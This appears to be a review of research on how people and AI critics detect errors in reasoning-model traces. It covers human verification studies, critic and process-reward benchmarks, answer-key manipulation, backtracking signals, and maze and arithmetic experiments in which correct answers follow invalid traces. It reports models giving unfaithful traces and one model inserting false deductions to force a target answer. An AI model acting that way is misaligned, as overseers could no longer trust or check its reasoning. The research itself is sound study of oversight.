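People do fairly well at finding planted errors in short traces. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to grade-school problems, each four to seven steps long. Those who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and named the faulty step 66.1% of the time. However, nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90%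 of them correctly. The students therefore accepted many faulty solutions, even though the problems were well below their level.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got a much higher figure. Their 50 participants read GPT-5 traces that averaged fewer than four steps. With ordinary step-by-step traces, participants identified the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the traces without one. Each participant read only one trace in this format. They also saw the same problem in five other formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have found the error by comparing versions.

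Lim and colleagues also asked people, about a different problem, which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact. For the same step-by-step format, agreement (alpha) was 0.30 on the first question and 0.07 on the second. These people barely agreed on which of about four steps mattered, although they could nearly always find a planted error.

Missing steps are harder to spot. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) detected few of them, possibly because readers supply an unstated premise themselves, as they do in everyday arguments. Participants who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more were also less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

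The traces that reasoning models write for hard problems are very different from solutions to easy problems with planted errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used raw DeepSeek-R1 traces for problems from the entrance exam to India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

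| | Answer only | Answer and full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Right answers accepted | 60.9% | 76.0% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 47% | about 45% |

The last row follows from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report. The whole gain came from participants accepting more of the right answers. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that reading the full trace helped anyone catch a wrong answer. Participants had to judge only the answer, not locate an error, but someone who had found the step that ruined the solution would presumably have rejected the answer.

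Readers' knowledge of the subject probably explains much of why they do better on the easier tests. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small comparison of ways to display traces, people reading raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, but they could easily check those answers themselves.

### Reading long traces, with and without a tool

Long traces also burden readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind five answers about the timing of events. Four groups of 25 each read a different kind of trace. One group read DeepSeek-R1's own traces, and another read correct traces that an algorithm had built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage.

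| Rating | DeepSeek-R1 traces | Algorithmic correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts supplied | 3.34 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.42 |

The first three ratings are out of 5. The paper calls all of these figures medians, though 3.46 looks more like a mean. A text can be possible to follow and still be tiring, so these ratings don't necessarily conflict with the 99.2% for legibility that Emmons and colleagues' Gemini grader gave DeepSeek-R1. Summaries of the same R1 traces scored 4.54 for ease of following, so length and clutter probably account for most of the gap.

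Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace, and three of the four learned most from R1's, which people had liked least. None of the raters had to find an error, so the ratings measure how the traces felt to read, not how many errors a reader would miss.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who each read a long, faulty trace, tried to identify the wrong steps and explained how they did so. One started by checking whether the plan was reasonable, another by examining the key assumptions and results, and a third by looking for errors where the model kept repeating itself. Several complained about the length and the lack of a summary. Four said that they could not connect conclusions to their premises once the model had branched or corrected itself. The users checked steps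 by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspect steps for a person to review. It splits the trace into sentences, and a language model identifies those that make checkable claims and the earlier sentences each one relies on. The tool checks facts by searching the web. For inferences, a language model translates the step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether it follows from its premises. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines from them to the steps that depend on them.

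In one session, a mathematics student followed these lines back through a 97-step trace, from the wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had written that it must borrow from the thousands digit but then failed to reduce that digit. The surveyed users had struggled to trace links of this kind. But a language model infers the links from the text, so they may differ from what the reasoning model actually used, just as a human reader's might.

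On 13 long traces with human labels, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct, so its flags need a lot of checking. Almost half of the false alarms occurred because the tool misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps compared with reading plain text, but they had no group that read plain text and did not report how often participants correctly identified the wrong step. The evidence of a benefit is therefore participants' opinions, which can mislead. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, participants most often chose one that splits the problem into sub-questions. They also saw nonexistent errors most often in that format, in 20.8% of error-free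 traces.

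## How well language models find errors in traces

A language model can read a long trace in seconds, so researchers have tried using a second model to check each trace. They mostly use either a critic, which is a general language model instructed to look for errors, or a process reward model, which is trained on labelled examples to score each step.

### How critics and process reward models work

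A language model may need only a prompt to act as a critic. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave general language models a mathematics problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The critic had to return the number of the first paragraph with an error, or −1 if it found none. It could reason at length before answering.

To build a process reward model, developers take an ordinary language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores whether a step is correct. They then train the model on solutions with a label for every step. Given a new solution, the model outputs a score at the end of each step without first writing any reasoning. The first step that scores below a chosen cut-off is the predicted first error.

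The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a widely used training set. Math-Shepherd uses a cheaper method, which labels each step with its continuation value, estimated from rollouts.

Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and compared it with three that other teams had trained on rollout estimates. Their model scored 56.5 out of 100 on their test, and the other three scored between 26.6 and 31.5. The four models did not all start from the same language model, so the difference in training labels may not explain the whole gap.

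### Scoring the first error

The test was ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to math problems from grade school to olympiad level. Twelve non-reasoning models wrote the solutions, which average five to nine steps, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each.

One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third paragraph gives the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The fourth paragraph correctly gives cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but because of the earlier sign error, the solution ends with 28 instead of 152. The critic should identify the third paragraph as the mistake. The fourth is an inherited error, and Zheng and colleagues score only the first error so that they don't have to label such steps.

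Their score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

In the F1 score, a is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic identifies exactly which step is wrong, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, so it is low if either share is low. For example, one small Qwen model accepted every correct grade-school solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The average of its two shares is about 58, but its F1 is 26.8.

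| Checker | Grade-school problems | Hardest olympiad set | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (process reward model) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The last two critics are early reasoning models, so by the end of 2024 a model could find the first error in most short solutions, at least where human experts could agree on it. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five gave the same verdict, which excluded about 30% of solutions. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set of olympiad problems, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%.

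Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found an error in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems. A reward based only on the final answer would miss these errors.

### Marking every error in a long trace

First-error scoring works better on short solutions with one error than on long traces, where a reasoning model may make a mistake, correct it and then make another. In the pens trace, a critic would get no credit for reporting step 3, where the model forgot the broken pens and so got the answer wrong, because the earlier multiplication error counts as the first even though the model corrected it.

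In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked critics to find every error in a trace. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 raw traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 helped to group the paragraphs of each trace into about 16 sections, each covering one subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked every section that contained an error. Automatic checks had already selected traces that probably had errors, so the benchmark mainly tests how well critics locate errors.

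DeltaBench uses the more common kind of F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty sections that the critic flags), and averages it across traces. If annotators marked steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the pens trace as wrong, a critic that reported only step 3 would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Under first-error scoring, the same critic would score zero because it missed step 1. Scores on DeltaBench and ProcessBench are therefore not directly comparable.

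The best critic on DeltaBench in early 2025, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. Its recall was 57% and its precision 37%, so it missed many faulty sections and most of its flags were false alarms. Reasoning models had lower F1 scores: 28.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 27.0% for o1-preview and 19.9% for o1-mini, which had been the best critic on ProcessBench. Stopping at the first error would lower a critic's recall on DeltaBench, but it can't fully explain o1-mini's low score, because the model's precision was also only 23%.

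Critics got worse as traces got longer, with F1 scores dropping markedly between traces of 1,000–3,000 tokens and those of 4,000–7,000. Process reward models were steadier, which He and colleagues attribute to the models scoring sections one after another. But their overall F1 scores were lower, with a best of 29.2%. The scores they give to sections may still help someone decide where to start reading. For the best of these models, the lowest-scoring section in a trace was faulty about 49% of the time.

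Most models were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Strategy errors are harder to find because the model has to go back to the question.

DeepSeek-R1 was also worse at finding errors in its own traces, where its F1 was 36% lower than on the other models' traces. The other two models that wrote traces showed smaller drops. Because the comparison uses different traces, it doesn't show whether R1 has particular trouble with its own errors or whether those errors are harder for any critic to find. Comparing several critics on the same model's errors would be a fairer test.

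### Proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find errors in solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions step by step, in the style of an exam answer. Most of the problems require an open-ended answer such as a proof, so a model can't judge a solution by recalling the final answer from its training data. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions.

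The annotators applied a strict standard, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough support. They marked 780 steps wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and process reward models. The table gives their F1 scores for deciding whether a solution is entirely correct and for naming the first wrong step. The scores use the same kind of formula as ProcessBench.

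| Checker | Is the solution entirely correct? | Which step is the first error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Every model in the table lost at least 19 points when it had to locate the error. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing on both tasks. That is right for a yes-or-no verdict, but it is much too high for localization, where the model chooses among about nine steps, so Gemini's score of 52.5 is far better than guessing.

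The weakest critics failed by approving almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 here. Some better models also accepted incomplete arguments too readily. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. A human annotator objected, but the critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

How a critic works through a solution can make a large difference to its score. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step judged wrong as the error, GPT-5's localization score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models scored lower. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, whose score for judging each step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts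 by the smaller gpt-oss model hardly helped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch. Models may therefore seem worse at finding their own mistakes partly because stronger models make subtler ones. That could also explain part of DeepSeek-R1's 36% drop in self-critique performance on DeltaBench.

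Pandit and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because the three models labelled a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly, which suggests that checking is easier than solving. But a critic that approves every step agrees with the human markers on exactly the steps that are correct, so its checking rate equals the solving rate. Beating the solving rate by a little is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding errors, and the first-error scores are more informative.

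These results describe models from 2025 and earlier. Critics have improved since, and a physics study from autumn 2026 tested several newer ones.

### Checking physics with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues were interested in a flaw in how researchers test critics. An evaluator usually has the correct answer and may show it to the critic. If the correct answer is 42 and the solution ends with 41, the critic can detect an error without reading any of the working.

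To measure this, they had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. On request, the models wrote up their solutions in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step. These 237 write-ups are tidier than raw thinking, which should make errors easier to locate.

Human annotators and a group of debating AI models separately labelled whether each final answer was correct and identified the first false step. Adjudicators settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed each label. People found the task hard even with careful rules and numbered steps. In a pilot, agreement on the exact step was only 0.434, where 1 would be perfect, and exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues also examined 99 questions closely and found that 16 had a wrong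 or physically defective reference answer.

According to the final labels, 130 solutions have no error, 83 have an error and a wrong answer, and 24 have an error but a correct answer. Eight critics looked for the first false step. The table shows how well they detected errors without seeing the reference answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and guessing would score 0.5.

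| Critic | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |

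DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly all the faulty solutions because it flagged nearly everything. Claude Fable 5 was much more discriminating, but it missed more than a quarter of the faulty solutions, so a solution it passed could still be faulty.

Giving the critics the reference answer and telling them it was correct raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Almost all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that critics flagged rose by about 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by about 8 points. With so few solutions, that fall could be due to chance, but the critics showed no sign of improvement on them.

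The 0.796 is misleading as a measure of how well critics find errors. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the key would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (78%) and raise no false alarms on the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than the average critic's with the same information, even though it could not locate any errors.

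### Where critics put the error

Detection had improved much more than localization. The table pools all the critics' verdicts on the 107 faulty solutions.

| Critic's verdict | Without the answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error, or no step named | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Named a step before the first false one | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named the first false step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |

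When a critic named a step, it was the right one about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% of the time with it. Having the answer made critics more likely to call a solution wrong but only slightly better at locating the error. Many of the extra steps they named came after the real error, as one would expect if critics worked backwards from the wrong answer, though Yeadon and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

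These averages include several weak critics, so the best ones may do considerably better. The labels also account for some of the misses. On 19 solutions, presumably those with the clearest errors, the human annotators, the AI debate and the final adjudication had all chosen the same step. Critics named that step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it. But on the full set, accepting a neighbouring step as correct did not improve the critics' scores after correcting for lucky guesses, so they were not just missing by one step.

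A full reference solution contains more information than a final answer and helps models find errors, but less than one might hope. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models solutions to mathematics problems, told them that each solution was wrong, and asked for the first error. The table shows how often the models identified the exact step in solutions from PRM800K. These solutions average about 13 steps, and random guessing scores 9.5%.

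| Model | Problem and wrong solution | Plus reference solution | Plus corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The reference solution may take a different approach from the faulty one, so there is often no matching line to compare. Srivatsa and colleagues had each model first use the reference to write a corrected version of the faulty solution, changing as little as possible. The last column shows the effect of adding this version instead of the reference. Most models improved, since the corrected version closely matched the faulty one and the first difference between them was a good candidate for the error.

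The exception was Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers had tuned for solving problems. When it corrected a solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false deductions later to force the right final answer. In one example, it failed to repair a step that it could solve when it worked on the problem by itself. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate the error in someone else's attempt.

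The paper's title is too strong, even for these older models. On a set of easier problems, GPT-4o found the exact step 54.5% of the time without a reference solution and 63.6% with one, compared with 18.3% for guessing. Even with the reference solution, though, it missed the exact step more than a third of the time. Models tended to place misreadings of the question later than they occurred, perhaps because a misreading becomes visible only once it affects a calculation.

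### When the answer key is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues then tested how much critics rely on an answer key. They gave seven critics 82 faulty solutions with wrong answers and told them that each solution's answer was the certified correct one. The share they flagged was about 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the same solutions with the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer.

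The false answer also led critics to approve solutions in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a critic working without an answer had identified the exact step that was wrong. When the prompt included the true answer, critics approved the solution in only 2 of these cases. When it included the false answer, they approved it in 98. The false answer also misled stronger critics. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

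The reverse manipulation made the critics report errors that did not exist. When they checked sound solutions against a wrong answer presented as the certified one, they flagged 58 percentage points more of them than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. Although only the answer key was wrong, an auditor might well believe such a report because it identifies a specific numbered step.

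A critic can reasonably rely on an answer given as correct, because a mismatch with a reliable key is excellent evidence of an error somewhere. But the critic then reports a location as if it had found the error by checking the steps. False keys also occur outside deliberate experiments, since 16 of the 99 closely reviewed questions had defective answers.

Few of the errors were serious in the 24 solutions with correct answers and false steps, where reading the reasoning should matter most. Eight were in exploratory passages or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that happened not to affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions.

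One of those two cases concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model had to say whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude was a different quantity in the question. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. A critic that only compared answers would miss this error. With only two such cases, the study can't show how often critics catch them, so the evidence is thinnest for errors that leave the final answer correct.

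### Backtracking as a warning sign

Another approach examines the structure of the trace rather than the content of its steps. Reasoning models often reverse what they wrote earlier, and the pattern of these reversals is somewhat predictive of whether the answer will be right.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces of Qwen3-8B attempting 60 AIME problems 100 times each. The same model, with its thinking mode off, then scored how strongly each line backtracked, for example by withdrawing a conclusion or redoing a derivation. The paper counts two backtracks as part of the same burst if they start within 500 words of each other.

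The table compares right and wrong traces on the 2024 problems, counting only moderate or stronger backtracks.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Typical position of the first one | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| Bursts of two or more, per trace | about 1.2 | about 3.9 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth of the trace is a backtrack | about 1.7% | about 10% |

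The ranges cover two nearby cut-offs for what counts as a moderate backtrack. Successful traces often had an early, isolated reversal, which came sooner than in failed traces. The warning sign is repeated backtracking near the end. This fits the finding by Nyandwi and colleagues that traces with a self-correction were right more often than other traces of the same problem. It also fits DeltaBench, where annotators judged about two-thirds of the models' reflections useless.

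Some of the gap may come from the problems themselves, since hard problems produce both more backtracking and more wrong answers, and these averages combine all the problems from one year. Trace length also gives some of the same information about whether an answer is wrong. On the 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.6% after discarding the 30% of traces that were over 12,000 words. But length doesn't fully explain the pattern at the end of the trace, because the comparison matches traces by relative position.

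A burst is a poor guide to where the wrong step is, because its lines may be where the model notices an earlier mistake. In one trace, the model looks for a number whose fourth power plus 1 is divisible by 17². It tries numbers of the form 2 + 17t and reaches an equation with −16 on the right-hand side. It observes that this equation has no solution, that a theorem guarantees one, and that the mistake must therefore be in the expansion of (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. Those lines form a burst, but in them the model correctly suspects an error it made before the burst began. The right-hand side should have been −17, since 2⁴ + 1 is 17.

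## Experiments with traces that a machine can check

When two readers disagree about whether a step is wrong, often nobody can settle the disagreement. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking steps mechanically wherever possible, instead of judging whether they look plausible. No program can reliably check free-form prose, so some researchers choose a task that a known procedure solves, write out every operation of that procedure in a fixed format, and train a small model on problems paired with these records. The model learns to write traces in the same format, and a program can then replay each trace and check every step.

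The researchers can then compare whether each response's trace is valid, meaning that every step obeys the procedure's rules, with whether its answer is correct. If models reached correct answers through valid steps, validity and correctness would be correlated.

### Searching a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open list" of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. At each turn it picks the open cell with the lowest value of

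f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. It moves that cell to a "closed list" and adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it reads off the path. Each operation is one entry in the trace. For example, "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds cell (1, 4), which is one move from the start and at least two from the goal.

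The checker replays these operations in order. It rejects the whole trace, even one with thousands of entries, if a single entry is malformed, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal, or whose search leads to a different path from the one the model then gives.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were trained from random initial weights so that earlier training could not affect the results. One group was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from swapped traces, in which each maze kept its own correct path but was given the A* search from an unrelated maze. The table shows the results on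 1,000 new mazes of the kind each model was trained on.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Even with flawless training traces, nearly a fifth of the correct paths in the random-wall mazes followed an invalid trace. Correct paths were also less likely to follow a valid trace on harder problems. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had a valid trace, compared with only 51.8% on problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

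The models trained on swapped traces wrote well-formed searches of some other maze, often starting from the wrong cell or walking through walls, yet they gave a correct path at least as often as the models trained on correct traces. When models trained on random-wall mazes were tested on cave-like mazes, which they had not seen in training, the one trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1%. Accuracy fell when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, and recovered when all the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training traces matters more than their meaning.

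### Higher accuracy, fewer valid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The table shows results for the random-wall model that had learned from correct traces. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| GRPO checkpoint | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct path and valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
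| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

Early in training, the model produced more correct paths with valid traces and more with invalid ones. By the last checkpoint, it solved far more mazes than at the start but solved fewer with a valid trace. Its traces were better formed, but they broke the rules of the search more often. Across all the test mazes, the share of responses whose first error was a malformed entry fell from 31% to 22%, while the share whose first error was an attempt to close a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

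Reinforcement learning did not lower trace validity in every model. In the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The paper reports only one GRPO run for each model, so it is hard to know how much the drop to 43.4% would vary between runs. Before any reinforcement learning, the listed validity was 81.1% for the first random-wall model and 58.9% for the second. Validity may have been calculated differently for the two models, because the second model's validity is just below its accuracy on every kind of maze, as it would be if the figures were shares of all problems.

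### Arithmetic with every dependency known

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on word problems, whose working doesn't look much like a maze search. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated arithmetic problems about things like the number of organs in each manatee. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

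The models had 124 million parameters and learned from examples alone, without reinforcement learning. The main model was trained on correct traces that had up to 15 operations and calculated only what the question required. The checker tests whether each name was defined earlier, each step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

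Some failures are visible in the trace alone, such as a wrong sum or a capital U where the trace defined only a lower-case u. Others are visible only when the trace is compared with the problem. Suppose a marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the organs per manatee, a trace should add the 21 glands to the 18 other organs. If it uses the number of manatees as its 21 instead, the step is wrong, even though the sum is still 21 + 18.

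Puduppully and colleagues tested the model on 4,096 problems at each length.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Failure visible in the trace alone | 1 | 56 | 366 |
| Failure visible only against the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

The checker classed none of these failures as arithmetic errors, so verifying only the arithmetic would have caught almost none of them. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces would also have passed a check for undefined names and broken formatting. Most of the rest did not parse, though a human reader might excuse some of those as typos.

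In 377 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer survived for one of four reasons:

- In 234 cases, the substitution gave the same value as the right one.
- In 119 cases, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20 cases, the wrong value reached the last calculation but the result still matched.
- In 4 cases, the trace never used the wrong value again.

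Such luck is more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often homework that looks sound is wrong. These cases also give little support to the idea that the model ignored its trace, since the numbers in the trace do lead to the answer, even though one of them comes from the wrong source.

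Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. Some models were trained on swapped traces, and others on traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences had been shuffled. None of these models produced a valid trace.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
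| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were practically useless on the longer problems. Correct traces greatly improved accuracy beyond the training range. The paper emphasizes the swapped model's 82% accuracy on problems of up to 15 operations, but a model with no trace scored 88% on these. The scrambled traces are better evidence that a trace can help without being valid. With a 30% scramble, the model was three times as accurate at 15 operations as it was without a trace. However, most of each scrambled trace was still readable, which a validity score of zero doesn't reflect.

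Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces helped in mazes but not in arithmetic because the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more calculations in sequence. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. When a calculation needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, and their content then matters.

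The same study gives a reason for caution about traces that look well planned. The designers of iGSM had found that their models calculated only the quantities a question required, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correct responses to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. Models trained on traces with unnecessary calculations also wrote far more of them.

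### Do the intermediate tokens have to mean anything?

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group ran the maze study and took part in the arithmetic one, infer that the text before an answer need not carry its apparent meaning. They suggest thinking of it as an addition to the prompt, which helps if

P(solution | task + added text) > P(solution | task)

This condition does not require the added text to be true, or even to be language. They accept that a trace may sometimes read as sound reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and advise users to verify the answer instead. Their other evidence includes a question-answering study in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models were more accurate after training on incorrect traces with correct answers than after training on correct traces.

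The models in these experiments differ considerably from the ones people use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest ones. Puduppully and colleagues likewise say that extrapolating directly from their models is unwarranted. A model trained only on mazes has no source for a meaning of "create 1 4" beyond its role in the training data, whereas a large model has been trained on millions of arguments in which "therefore" usually introduces a conclusion supported by the preceding text.

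The maze study includes a small test of this objection, and the results support it more than Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with A* traces written in English sentences. On the three kinds of loop-free maze in the test, the model trained on correct traces found at least 99% of paths, and every trace that led to a correct path was valid. On the hardest of the three, it scored 99.3%, compared with 76.6% for the model trained on swapped traces and 78.2% for the model trained without traces. Swapped traces beat no traces on only one of the five kinds of maze, by 0.7% to 0.2%. On the cave-like mazes, the model trained without traces did best. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, but this is true only in the sense that the model could still find paths after writing a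 nonsensical trace.

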